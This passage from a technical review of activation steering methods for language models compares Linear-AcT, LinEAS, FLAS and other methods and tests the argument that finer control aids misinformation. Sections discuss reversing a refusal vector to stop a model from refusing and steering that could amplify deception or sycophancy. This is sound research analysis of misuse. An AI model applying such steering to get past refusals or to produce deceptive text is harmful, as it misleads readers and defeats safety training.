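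With Linear-AcT, the median share of texts on the concept peaked at 87% near λ = 1. Stronger settings made the text less fluent and the concept rarer. Mean-AcT peaked at about λ = 2.5, so it needed more than one full mean shift. These results, unlike those for toxicity, are evidence that the fitted slope matters, at least for making λ = 1 a sensible default. Inference-time intervention reached a similar share with similar fluency, but at a strength of about 5, and its best strength for toxicity was different.

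The published examples show the effect of raising λ. With the football map at λ = 0.5, the model told a fairy tale about a woman who played soccer with her friends. At λ = 1, it wrote about the history of the sport instead. The judge checked only for the topic, so a text could pass while being wrong. For example, the cloud map at full strength produced a passage that placed Bermuda in both hemispheres.

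The 87% figure also depends on the model and set-up. Dixon and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same concepts, steering at all layers at full strength (λ = 1), and found the concept in 71% of texts from Gemma-2-2B but only 25% from Llama-3.2-3B. MMLU accuracy fell from 55% to 47% in Gemma and from 56% to 43% in Llama, far more than in the toxicity tests.

### LinEAS: training all the layers together

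Fitting the layers in sequence lets each map take account of the earlier ones, but not of what it will do to the later ones. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, address this with LinEAS, short for linear end-to-end activation steering. LinEAS keeps the straight line for each activation but trains all the slopes and shifts together, using one loss for the whole network:

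loss = sum over all layers and activations of (1/n) × Σ (T(a)ᵢ − bᵢ)²

Here T(a)ᵢ and bᵢ are the i-th smallest steered source value and the i-th smallest target value. In the earlier example, the unsteered values 1, 2, 3 have a loss of (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7, against the target 2, 4, 6. The mean shift reduces the loss to about 0.7, and the fitted line reduces it to zero. Training adjusts the maps step by step to lower the total loss. If a change in an early layer makes a later layer's activations fit worse, that worse fit adds to the total.

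This is slower because the line can no longer be fitted with a simple formula. With 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, training took 564 seconds, compared with 16 for Linear-AcT. In *LinEAS*, the final version of the paper, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues emphasise that a handful of unpaired sentences is enough. The table shows the percentage of toxic outputs with 32 and with 1,024 sentences of each kind.

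| Model | Unsteered | Linear-AcT, 32 | LinEAS, 32 | Linear-AcT, 1,024 | LinEAS, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 4.00 | 1.60 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.30 | 2.23 | 2.30 | 1.42 | 1.70 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Qwen-7B | 3.92 | 2.25 | 1.88 | 1.65 | 1.52 |

With few sentences, LinEAS did clearly better than Linear-AcT on Gemma2-2B, somewhat better on the two Qwen models and no better on DeepSeek-7B. With more data its lead shrank, and on DeepSeek-7B Linear-AcT did better. But LinEAS was less sensitive to the choice of layer. At the normalisation layers of DeepSeek-7B, Linear-AcT with 32 sentences raised toxicity to 5.62%, while LinEAS lowered it to 2.30%.

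An added penalty can also push most slopes to exactly 1 and most shifts to 0, which leaves most activations unchanged. In Qwen-7B, editing about 1% of the activations reduced toxicity as much as editing all of them and did less damage to perplexity and MMLU scores.

LinEAS helped most when the researchers combined two concepts, which plain vector addition does poorly. They trained separate maps for day, night, elephants, football and fishing, and applied them to Gemma2-2B in pairs, one map after the other. Both concepts appeared in 19% of the texts with LinEAS and in 1.3% with Linear-AcT. For single concepts, Linear-AcT was slightly better, at 82% against 73%. Asking for both concepts in the prompt worked in 17% of cases, almost as often as combining the LinEAS maps.

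A LinEAS map still applies to all text, including text that needs no correction. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adds a strength that depends on the input. When the strength and the maps were trained together on the source loss alone, the strength was close to 1 for every input, because that loss doesn't reward leaving activations unchanged. Adding a penalty for changing activations that should stay the same fixed this.

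### Where the simplifications fail

Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that Linear-AcT assumes each activation can be mapped along a straight line, independently of the others. LinEAS uses the same form of map. A straight line works poorly if the target values form separate groups. For example, if the source values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the target values are 0, 0, 10, 10, the least-squares line is T(a) = 4a − 5, which gives −1, 3, 7, 11. The 3 and 7 fall in the gap between the groups, where there are no target values. The researchers report that most activations in current models form a single group, which makes this less of a problem in practice.

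Linear-AcT treats each activation independently, so it can miss a concept that depends on how activations vary together. Suppose two activations take the values (1, 1) or (3, 3) in source text, and (1, 3) or (3, 1) in target text. Each activation takes the values 1 and 3 in both kinds of text, so the fitted map changes nothing, even though the combinations are entirely different.

A method called CHaRS avoids this by grouping whole activation vectors into clusters and moving each source cluster towards target clusters. Makarov (2026) proved in *One Vector or Many?* that the movements of the clusters, weighted by cluster size, always average to the difference of means, however one pairs the clusters. Suppose two equally large source clusters lie at 0 and 10, and two equally large target clusters lie at 2 and 20. The movements are 2 and 10 with one pairing and 20 and −8 with the other, and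 both average 6, the difference between the means. The clusters therefore matter only if the method treats different tokens differently enough.

Makarov compared the standard version of CHaRS with Mean-AcT on two small models, at two strengths, and found the two methods statistically equivalent in all eight tests of toxicity and perplexity. He then built a version that fits clusters to individual tokens and moves each token mainly according to its nearest clusters. At high strength, toxicity was 37–39% lower than with the mean shift in Gemma-2-2B and 51–61% lower in Granite-3.1-2B, with somewhat higher perplexity. However, a nearly constant map built from the same clusters also lowered toxicity by 14–30% relative to the mean shift, so part of the gain may come from a better overall direction.

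The maps also reproduce any flaws in their samples. A map fitted to sentences about football reflects everything that distinguishes them from the source sentences, including wording and unrelated subjects. Dixon and colleagues criticise AcT and LinEAS for giving each sentence equal weight, however weakly it expresses the concept. They gave more weight to the sentences they estimated had contributed most to the model's representation of the concept. For LinEAS on Gemma-2-2B, this reduced toxicity on held-out comments from 9.5% to 1.8%, as scored by an LLM judge, with no loss on MMLU. For AcT, the same weighting raised the share of texts on the chosen concept only from 71% to 72%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 47% to 27%, barely above guessing.

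## Why do newer methods move activations along a path?

Linear-AcT lets the size of a shift depend on the activation's current value, but it makes the whole shift at once. Flow-based steering moves the activation in several small steps, calculating each from the activation's current position. The aim is to move an activation a long way towards a concept without leaving it somewhere the later layers handle badly. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces the main example here, FLAS, short for flow-based activation steering.

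### What a single shift assumes

Adding a fixed vector makes sense if one direction captures the concept, one step along it is enough, and every token needs the same step. According to Jin and colleagues, most designers of steering methods adopt such assumptions without testing them. Later methods drop only some of these assumptions. Linear-AcT, for example, still takes one step and needs a new map for every concept.

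The assumption about tokens is the easiest to check, because researchers can measure how a prompt changes a model's activations at each token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, took answers that a model had written under an instruction to be sycophantic. They compared the model's activations on those answers with and without the instruction, and subtracted one set from the other to isolate the instruction's effect. In Llama-3.2-3B, the effect was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas a fixed vector changes activations by the same amount at every token.

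### The velocity field

FLAS replaces the steering vector with a velocity field, v(h, t, c). This is a function of the current activation h, a time t and a plain-language description c of the concept, such as "phrases indicating time indicators or duration". It returns the direction and speed at which the activation should move. Starting from the unsteered activation h(0), FLAS takes N steps:

h(k+1) = h(k) + (T/N) · v(h(k), kT/N, c)

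The result, h(N), replaces the original activation and goes on to the next layer. The flow time T is the steering strength, like α for vectors and λ for transport.

Vector addition is the special case of this formula where v returns the same vector δ for every activation and time. Each of the N steps then adds (T/N)δ, for a total of Tδ, which is vector addition with α = T. Linear-AcT also fits the formula, as a single step whose velocity is the mapped activation minus the original one.

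To see how a path can bend, suppose an activation has only two entries, (x, y), and the velocity is (1, x). The first entry then grows at a steady rate, and the second grows faster as the first gets larger. With T = 2 and N = 2, each step adds the velocity once. Starting from (0, 0):

Step 1: v = (1, 0), so (0, 0) → (1, 0)

Step 2: v = (1, 1), so (1, 0) → (2, 1)

The activation first moves sideways and then diagonally. A single step with T = 2 would use only the first velocity and end at (2, 0), leaving the second entry unchanged. The total move also depends on the starting point. From (1, 0), two steps of the same size lead through (2, 1) to (3, 3), a total move of (2, 3) instead of (2, 1). Doubling T to 4, still with two steps, takes the first activation to (4, 4). Doubling the original move would take it to (4, 2), so changing the flow time does not simply scale the edit as changing α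 does.

### How FLAS learns the field

The velocity field is a small neural network built like one transformer layer. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it has 97.6 million. The network uses attention to process the concept description, takes earlier tokens into account, and outputs a separate velocity for each token.

Jin and colleagues trained the velocity network on about 16,000 concepts, using prompts paired with answers that express the concept, with no need for contrasting answers. Training steers the language model, whose own weights stay fixed, and adjusts the velocity network to make the example answers more likely. The researchers drew T at random between 0.5 and 2 at every training step, so the network had to work at many strengths, and an operator can choose T later without retraining. They also penalized the network when its final velocities for different concepts pointed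 in similar directions.

Because FLAS takes a description of the concept as input, one trained network can steer towards concepts that were not in its training data. Contrastive activation addition requires someone to collect examples for each new concept, whereas FLAS needs only a short phrase. This is as convenient for harmful uses as for beneficial ones, though the operator still needs access to the model's activations. FLAS also slows text generation. With three steps, each token took 1.52 times as long on the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.39 times as long on a 9-billion-parameter model.

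### What the AxBench score measures

Jin and colleagues tested FLAS on AxBench, the benchmark on which sparse autoencoders did worse than difference of means. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the LLM judge's three scores, for concept (C), instruction (I) and fluency (F), each from 0 to 2:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The combined score is zero if any of the three scores is zero, so an otherwise perfect answer that ignores the concept gets zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and one with 1, 2 and 1 gets 1.2.

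Wu and colleagues checked the judge against five people, who each scored 30 steered answers. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* reports that the judge's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.58, and that the human scores correlated with each other at 0.57. The judge is therefore about as reliable as another person, but neither is very reliable for a single answer.

The score also leaves out much of what matters for misinformation, including whether the answer is true. The fluency judge is told to ignore relevance, informativeness and coherence with any wider context. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the concept was numerical references and the question was about Nietzsche's influence on modern culture. FLAS made the model invent a numerical rating system for his ideas, and the answer scored 1.2. A prompted answer that discussed the philosophy without numerical references scored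 0.

### How FLAS compares with prompting

The table gives average AxBench scores for two Gemma 2 models, separately for concepts in the training data ("seen") and new ones ("unseen"). HyperSteer trains a large network to produce a steering vector from a concept's description. Prompt steering replacement, Heyman and Vandeputte's method, imitates the effect of a prompt on the activations. A dash means there is no score.

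| Method | 2B, seen | 2B, unseen | 9B, seen | 9B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |
| Linear-AcT, one layer | 0.144 | – | 0.270 | – |
| Linear-AcT, all layers | 0.187 | – | 0.161 | – |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Prompt steering replacement, all layers | 0.871 | – | 1.120 | – |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

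On the smaller model, FLAS beats prompting by a wide margin on unseen concepts. The 95% interval for its score runs from 0.968 to 1.060, while prompting scores 0.762. FLAS also used T = 2 throughout, whereas AxBench chose the best strength for each concept when it scored most of the older methods.

On the larger model, FLAS leads prompting on unseen concepts by only 0.022, which is less than the margin of error on the smaller model. Jin and colleagues also took the prompting scores from earlier work and made their own list of unseen concepts because the original was not public, so the result is best read as a tie. Moving to the larger model improved prompting much more than FLAS, perhaps because larger models follow instructions better. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* measured a wider set of side effects and found that no steering method, including FLAS, expressed concepts more strongly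 than prompting without also doing more damage.

Linear-AcT scored low on AxBench, whereas in an earlier test up to 87% of its texts were on the chosen concept. The gap may arise because AxBench supplied only 72 pairs of examples per concept, about a tenth as many as the earlier test, and also required the model to answer an unrelated question. A poor choice of strength is unlikely to explain it, because Jin and colleagues tried 11 strengths and kept the best.

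The path explains only part of FLAS's success. On unseen concepts in the smaller model, FLAS scored 0.837 with one step, 0.970 with two and 1.015 with three, but ten steps raised the score only to 1.020. Even the one-step version beat prompting and scored far higher than Linear-AcT.

The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as training on the text the model produces and learning from thousands of concepts. The number of concepts clearly mattered, since FLAS did not overtake prompting until it was trained on between 1,900 and 5,500 of them, and its score was still rising at 16,000. Removing the part of the network that reads the description cut the score to 0.109.

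### What happens at higher strengths

Jin and colleagues compared FLAS with difference of means, Linear-AcT and a learned steering method called ReFT-r1 at a range of strengths on the 9-billion-parameter model. The scores of the other three methods collapsed at high strengths. FLAS's concept score kept rising up to T = 4, twice the largest value used in training, while its scores for instruction following and fluency remained high.

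The smaller model was less stable. Its fluency score fell to about 0.85 out of 2 at T = 4, although the concept score rose to 1.33. Without the penalty for similar velocities, fluency dropped to about 0.2 and the concept score peaked much earlier, near T = 1.5. So stability depends on the model and the field's training, as well as on moving in steps. T = 4 also isn't equivalent to any particular α or λ, which makes it hard to compare methods at the same strength.

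### Other ways to build a path

ODESteer fits a nonlinear classifier to activations with and without the desired behaviour, then moves activations along a path up the classifier's gradient, recalculating the direction after each step. It needs a new classifier for each behaviour. It reduced toxicity well in some tests, but *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of only 0.08 to 0.10 for it on ten AxBench concepts in three small models, so moving in several steps is not enough to make a method work.

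*Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (Li, Bergner and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSteer, a method for making reasoning models less long-winded. FlowSteer trains a network to learn a velocity field that carries activations from wordy reasoning towards those from concise reasoning. The training examples are straight lines between pairs of activations, but the learned paths generally curve. This is because many of the lines cross at any one point, and the network learns their average direction, which changes along the path.

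On the training problems, the steered activations were on average 5.4 times closer to the target distribution than with a fixed vector. The effect on answers was more modest. In a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five maths and coding tests was 74.5%, compared with 73.1% for the fixed vector and 68.5% without steering. The answers averaged 4,181 tokens, compared with 4,605 and 5,327.

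UniSteer, like FLAS, uses one network for many plain-language descriptions, but it first learns to turn random noise into activations that fit a description. To edit an activation, it runs this process partly backwards, towards noise, and then forwards again under a new description. On the ten AxBench concepts, it scored 0.74 and 0.68 in two Qwen models. In a small Llama model it scored 0.36, below the 0.42 reached by a method trained separately for each concept. These scores can't be compared with those of FLAS, which come from other models and many more concepts.

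UniSteer can also take several requirements in one description, which should help because adding several vectors works poorly. The gains were small: on prompts with ten requirements, steering raised the share of rule-checked requirements that Qwen2.5-7B met from 10.4% to 13.1%. On prompts with five requirements, steering did not improve on the 21.5% met without it. Shi and colleagues warn that the same control could strengthen deception or sycophancy.

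Activations in the same layer have similar lengths, so COBRAS, the method in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, treats them as points on a sphere and moves them along arcs, changing their direction but not their length. At each step, it pulls the activation towards nearby desired examples and pushes it away from undesired ones. The weights for these pulls and pushes come from a Schrödinger bridge, which is the smallest change needed for a random motion to turn one distribution into another.

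In Llama 3.1 8B, COBRAS reduced the average toxicity score from 0.218 to 0.107, while ODESteer reduced it to 0.124 and Linear-AcT to 0.199. With two steps and a quarter of the examples, COBRAS scored only 1.8 points lower on a test of truthful and informative answers. Most of the benefit seems to need very few steps, as with FLAS.

### Does activation space itself curve?

Jin and colleagues plotted the paths that activations took in a ten-step version of FLAS. For every concept, the activation first moved in much the same direction, then turned sharply and moved toward a region specific to that concept. At T = 2 and T = 3, the late steps had cosine similarities above 0.7 with one another but below 0.25 with the early steps. The total moves of different tokens had an average similarity of 0.29, whereas adding a fixed vector would give 1. Jin and colleagues conclude that effective steering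 has to be curved, gradual and different for each token, and that earlier ideas about the geometry of activation space may be incomplete.

The plots show that FLAS learned curved paths, but not that steering needs them. Later layers receive only the end point, h(N), so a one-step method that calculated the same total move for each activation would produce the same text. The path may just be a good way to calculate that move. Taking three steps also means running the network three times, and Jin and colleagues tried larger networks only with three steps, so the gain over one step could come from the extra computation.

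Training may also account for part of the bend. The penalty for similar velocities applies only to the last step, so it pushes concepts apart at the end of the path but not at the start. A curved path does not require a curved space, since the path in the worked example bends on a flat plane.

Heyman and Vandeputte's results also suggest that curved paths within a layer are not essential. Their method keeps one direction z per layer and changes only the strength from token to token:

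h′ = h + α · s(h) · z

Here s(h) is a simple, non-negative function of the token's activation. The researchers trained it so that the edited activations match those produced by a prompt. Applied at all layers, the method beat prompting on seen concepts in both models but scored below FLAS. Steering at every layer still moves the activation in a series of small steps, with the model's own computation between them. But on the 9-billion-parameter model, even one fixed vector at one layer scored 0.903 when trained this way, against 0.322 for difference of means. How researchers find a direction can therefore matter more than whether the activation follows a curve.

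## What is the argument that finer control helps misinformation?

The argument starts from the idea that someone who can control the properties of a text more precisely can also control the ones that help a false claim seem true. Researchers who build control methods often raise this possibility, usually in a sentence or two near the end of a paper, but they don't test it.

### Warnings from the researchers

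An early example used a different kind of language model. Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*, built a small model that starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into word vectors. At each step, they used a classifier's gradients to push the vectors towards a required property, much as Dathathri and colleagues had done with GPT-2's activations. When they required a particular grammatical structure, the sentences scored 86 out of 100 for matching it, compared with 18 for an earlier method.

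In an appendix, Li and colleagues write that such control could make a model more truthful, but that one could also imagine "more powerful targeted disinformation". Their example is narrative wedging, which usually means tailoring messages to particular groups to deepen divisions. They suggest watermarking, which hides a detectable pattern in generated text, as a possible remedy. Their own model was far from capable of such disinformation. It was trained on restaurant reviews and five-sentence stories, and at least one of the stories it generated made little sense.

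In *DuNST*, Feng, Yi and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write film reviews with a chosen sentiment and news text on a chosen topic. They make the stronger claim that, because the model is easier to control, it is "likely to produce more plausible texts like fake news". Their results support the claim about control better than the claim about plausibility. The model's news text scored 93.6 for matching the chosen topic, against 90.5 for the best competing method. Five annotators rated the fluency of the text at 4.01, against 3.97 for the same competitor, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study did not test whether readers believed the text. Feng and colleagues add that the generated text could also help to train fake-news detectors.

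Spangher, Hua and colleagues (2023), in *Sequentially Controlled Text Generation*, come closer to explaining why control might help. They gave each sentence of a news article a role, such as main event, earlier event or expectation, and made GPT-2 follow the sequence. In their best version, 89% of sentences had the intended role, compared with 93% in the original human articles and 20% when GPT-2 saw only the headline. They call the risk acute in news, because fake outlets want false stories to look true. They add that misinformation detectors that rely on an article's structure might stop working.

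Their experiment, on ten articles, only partly supports this. Two annotators with journalism experience rated the logical flow of GPT-2's uncontrolled articles at 4.7 out of 5, higher than that of any controlled version. The researchers also edited GPT-2's activations, the closest of their methods to steering. This gave at most 69% of sentences the intended role and did worse than adjusting the output probabilities.

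Rodríguez and colleagues reason that AcT, an activation steering method, could in theory add or remove any concept, and so might lead to "censorship or misinformation tools". Their tests on language models were much narrower, covering toxicity, seven everyday topics and multiple-choice questions about truthfulness.

Two warnings from 2026 are more specific. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) changed the tone of a Llama model's sentences while keeping the event and its good or bad outcome the same. They warn that similar techniques could make messages more persuasive, emotionally manipulative or misleading, especially in mental health support. They tested tone and whether the outcome stayed the same, but not persuasion. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) made a vector that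 led to safer answers to jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training. Morise notes that reversing the vector may increase unsafe behaviour, but did not test this.

Other statements from the same year are more general. Ye and colleagues mention that steering could induce incorrect outputs, and *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) lists hallucination and sycophancy among the behaviours it could amplify. Dixon and colleagues and *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describe steering as dual use but do not mention misinformation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) is unusual in comparing stronger control with simpler methods. It acknowledges that simpler methods such as difference of means already carry risks of eliciting deception, and adds that "stronger control may amplify them".

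Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built the EasySteer toolkit, list only benefits in their broader impact statement, among them easier access for researchers without specialised training. In a separate ethics statement, they acknowledge dual use and ask users to keep to legitimate research and disclose any changes in a model's behaviour. They don't mention misinformation in either statement. Several major conferences in the field ask for statements of this kind, so the presence or absence of a warning is only weak evidence of how dangerous a method is.

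### The argument in five premises

Most of these warnings go straight from control to misuse. To test the argument, one has to fill in the steps between:

1. Steered text can stay coherent.
2. Steering can control the properties that matter for deception, such as truthfulness, tone and slant.
3. Readers are more likely to believe false text that has been given those properties.
4. Steering offers something that prompting and fine-tuning do not.
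5. Safeguards do not cancel the gain.

If all five hold, steering leads more people to believe false claims than would otherwise have done so. A simple formula shows why each is necessary. Suppose a false story would reach N readers if nothing stopped it. Let b be the share of readers who believe the steered version when they see it, and c the share of readers whom safeguards protect from seeing it. Let b₀ and c₀ be the same shares for the best version that prompting or fine-tuning can produce. Then

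extra believers = N × [(1 − c) × b − (1 − c₀) × b₀]

In a hypothetical example with 100,000 readers, 12% of those who see a steered story believe it, compared with 10% for a prompted one. If safeguards protect 20% of readers from either version, steering adds 100,000 × (0.8 × 0.12 − 0.8 × 0.10) = 1,600 believers. If prompting can also reach 12%, steering adds none. If prompting stays at 10% but steered text is easier to detect, so that safeguards protect 40% of readers from it, steering produces 800 fewer believers than prompting.

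Coherence and control both enter the argument through b, and both have to hold at the same steering strength. If researchers test them separately, at different strengths, both premises could appear true even if no setting is useful to a deceiver.

Because the argument needs all five premises, someone who considers each one 80% likely, and independent of the others, should give the whole argument a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The premises are probably linked, though, since a more capable model may both stay coherent under steering and respond to it more precisely. They are also matters of degree, so it is more useful to ask how large each effect is.

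A failed premise rarely leaves nothing behind, as the table shows.

| If this fails | What could still be true |
|---|---|
| Steered text stays coherent | Steering helps with short messages, or with drafts that a person then edits |
| Steering controls truthfulness, tone or slant | Steering sets the topic or format of false text whose claims come from the prompt |
| Readers believe such text more | Steering produces more varied false text, or text that gets past detectors |
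| Steering beats prompting and fine-tuning | Language models make misinformation worse, but steering adds nothing |
| Safeguards do not cancel the gain | Steering helps only where safeguards do not reach, such as private messages |

The weaker conclusion about detectors comes from Spangher and colleagues. It requires only a detector that uses structure as a clue and a method that can imitate that structure, so it holds even if readers don't find the text any more convincing.

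The argument also needs fewer premises when the misinformation is accidental, such as errors caused by a vector for friendliness. The developer has already chosen steering, so its advantage over prompting no longer matters. The argument only requires that the answers still read well and that nobody notices the errors. *How Far Can You Steer?* gives a reason to take this seriously, since a steering setting can pass the benchmarks that researchers chose to protect a model's abilities and still damage abilities those benchmarks don't test.

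### Reversing a map towards truthful text

The most common reason for thinking that steering can make a model less truthful is the symmetry argument, according to which any method for making a model more truthful can also be used to make it less so.

An operator who steers by adding a vector needs only to make α negative to reverse the effect. Reversal has worked for some other properties, such as sycophancy in Llama 2. Du and colleagues could also shift tone from formal to casual and back, using a separate direction for each tone.

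A transport map takes slightly more effort, because someone has to exchange the source and target samples and fit the map again. Linear-AcT's slope in the original direction is ω = rσ₂/σ₁. In the other direction it is ω′ = rσ₁/σ₂, so

ω × ω′ = r²

The two maps undo each other exactly only if r = 1, meaning the sorted source and target values lie on a straight line. For example, with source values 1, 2, 3 and target values 0, 0, 6, the forward map is 3a − 4 and the refitted reverse map is 0.25b + 1.5. Applying the forward map and then the reverse map turns 1, 2, 3 into 1.25, 2, 2.75. The error is small even for these badly matched samples, so it is hardly an obstacle to misuse. FLAS doesn't need a reverse map, since the operator can describe a different concept instead.

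Reversing the edit is therefore easy, but it is much less clear whether the reversed edit produces useful lies. Suppose the library's notice gives the day it closes, the reason and the day it reopens, and that each has six plausible false alternatives. There are then 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 versions in which all three are false. A deceiver usually wants a particular version and needs every sentence to agree with it, but a vector that pushes away from the truth contains no information about which version to write. The model could also become less truthful by contradicting itself or writing nonsense, which would not help the deceiver.

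The output also depends on the examples used to make the map. If the false examples are popular misconceptions, the reversed map should lead towards popular misconceptions. If someone made them by swapping words at random, it may lead towards gibberish.

A vector can also contain much more than its name suggests. Morise found that only four of the ten most influential features in the safety vector related directly to harmful content or to complying and refusing. The other six responded to phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". Reversing the vector would push against those features too, with effects that are hard to predict.

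The two directions may also differ in distance. Suppose false statements average −1 along the truthful direction, true ones average 1, and the model's ordinary answers are already at 0.8. Reaching the true average takes a move of 0.2, while reaching the false average takes a move of 1.8, nine times as far. Large moves tend to damage the text, so a small push that improves truthfulness is little evidence that the model would still write well after a large push the other way. Torop and colleagues' inverted vectors, which suppress the concept they detect, are another reason for doubt.

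The symmetry argument is more convincing for a vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The vector cannot supply a specific falsehood, but an operator could put one in the prompt and reverse the vector to stop the model from refusing. Steering would then serve only as a way around refusals, so its value to a deceiver would depend on how often the model would otherwise refuse and how easily other methods could prevent those refusals.

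Someone who wants steering itself to supply a specific falsehood can instead build a vector for that one fact. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a steered model answers that the capital of the UK is Paris. The answer is fluent and specific, but hardly any reader would believe it, and the vector targets only a single fact.

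## Does steering make text less coherent?

Strong steering damages text, with effects ranging from small contradictions to repeating one word endlessly. Weak or selective steering does much less damage. The first premise of the misinformation argument, that steered text can stay coherent, therefore depends on finding a setting that changes the text enough to be useful while keeping it readable.

### Why strong steering breaks text

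Strong steering can push activations outside the range the model's later layers were trained on. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared activation steering with forms of fine-tuning and found that, in each, stronger control made the target concept more likely but coherent, on-task text less likely. This decline occurred mainly once the activations had left the region that produces valid text.

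*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proved that if the added vector is very large, the model gives almost the same next-word scores whatever the user asked. This happens because a transformer rescales its final vector before it computes the scores, so the added vector outweighs everything else. For example, adding the earlier steering vector v = (2, 0, −1) with α = 100 to the activations of two prompts, (1, 3, 2) and (4, −1, 0), gives (201, 3, −98) and (204, −1, −100). Rescaled to length one, these become (0.90, 0.01, −0.44) and (0.90, 0.00, −0.44).

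Steering can make a few words dominate the model's predictions. With a vector for joy, the most likely next words included "happiness" and "laughter". With a vector for lying, they included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth", which are related to lying but don't form a lie.

At moderate strengths, most words related to the concept first become more likely and then less likely again, as a few others take over. Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer that there is a "sweet spot" in between. For small α, they also show that

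increase in prediction error ≈ c × α²

where c depends on the model and the vector and is never negative. Halving the strength therefore cuts the damage to about a quarter. The proof uses a much simplified model, but the same U-shaped curve appeared in the real models they tested on a million tokens of web text. The measure is harsh, though, because it counts the intended change as an error. A model steered towards joy will predict ordinary web pages less well even if its own joyful text is flawless.

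Steering can also change which earlier words the model uses. Each attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and gives the most weight to the best matches. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) studies steering that adds a vector r, multiplied by a strength λ, to the queries. This changes the score of a token with key k by λ(r · k)/√d, where d is the number of entries in the key. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens normally received 80% of the weight. Steering moved weight away from these tokens, and stronger steering moved more. Something similar may explain why steered models stray from the question, although steering the residual stream changes much more than the queries.

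### How errors build up

A model predicts each token from the text so far, including its own mistakes. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of making the text incoherent. The chance that the text is still coherent after n tokens is then 0.999ⁿ, which is 95% for 50 tokens, 74% for 300 and 37% for 1,000. Real models recover from some mistakes, but a mistake can also make the next one more likely.

Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, while building an art installation. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model continued Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon* in passages of about 150 tokens, each generated from its own earlier output, while steering moved the text between calm and storm. With no intervention, an LLM judge rated 82% of passages as clean when the preceding ten were clean, but 28% when all ten were degenerate.

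Steering made degenerate text more common, but the model often produced it without steering. In runs of 529 passages, the judge labeled 50% degenerate without steering, 44% when a prompt set the mood, 65% with ordinary steering, and 58% with a method that chose among several steered candidates. These rates are high partly because the model is small and partly because the judge counted any drift from Conrad's story as degenerate, even in readable prose.

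Errors from steering do not always accumulate. *VERS* (2026) describes steering a reasoning model only at paragraph breaks, which make up 3–5% of tokens. Each answer contained about 36 of these edits, yet the effect of steering did not fade, and repetition fell as the answer went on. The edits barely changed the probabilities of later tokens, except for those directly after a break. The answers were solutions to maths problems, where each step constrains the next more tightly than in a news article.

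### Summaries that invent facts before they fall apart

Summaries make a good test because the source shows what they should contain. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters while the models summarised chat dialogues, news articles and scientific papers. They used difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity at a range of strengths, usually on 250 documents per setting.

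Steering changed topic, sentiment and readability. For news summaries by the smallest Llama model, the average sentiment score was −0.08 with a neutral prompt, 0.27 with a prompt that asked for optimism and 0.79 with strong steering. Stronger steering also made the summaries worse. The model first began to invent facts that suited the steering, such as happy events that were not in the source. At still higher strengths, it repeated words associated with the vector. Steering for sentiment led to more invented facts than steering for readability, presumably because the model had to add cheerful events to make a summary of a grim article cheerful.

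For misinformation, the order of the two stages matters more than the eventual collapse. As steering gets stronger, a summary becomes partly false while it still reads as a summary, and only later becomes incoherent. This could cause accidental misinformation, since someone who only wanted a warmer tone could publish invented facts without noticing. Steering is less useful to a deceiver with a particular story to tell, because the vector controls the tone of the invented facts but not their content. Braun and colleagues noticed the two stages by reading outputs, and their automatic scores do not count invented facts, so it is unclear how often steering adds them.

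Toxicity was different because safety training made the models resist it. When steering alone was strong enough to overcome that resistance, the output had often broken down into loops of toxic words. This breakdown was an accidental but weak safeguard, because steering combined with a prompt that encouraged toxicity made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model produce toxic text that didn't completely collapse.

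The same combination gave the best balance of control and quality for the other properties. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, it needed about a third of the steering strength to produce a given change in sentiment. Larger models also kept their quality at strengths that badly damaged smaller ones. Both findings weaken any conclusion drawn from small models steered without a prompt.

### Fifty behaviours in one model

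Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, report much greater damage. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from double spacing to deception, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100. Steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted answers. They averaged 44.0 for relevance to the question, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models.

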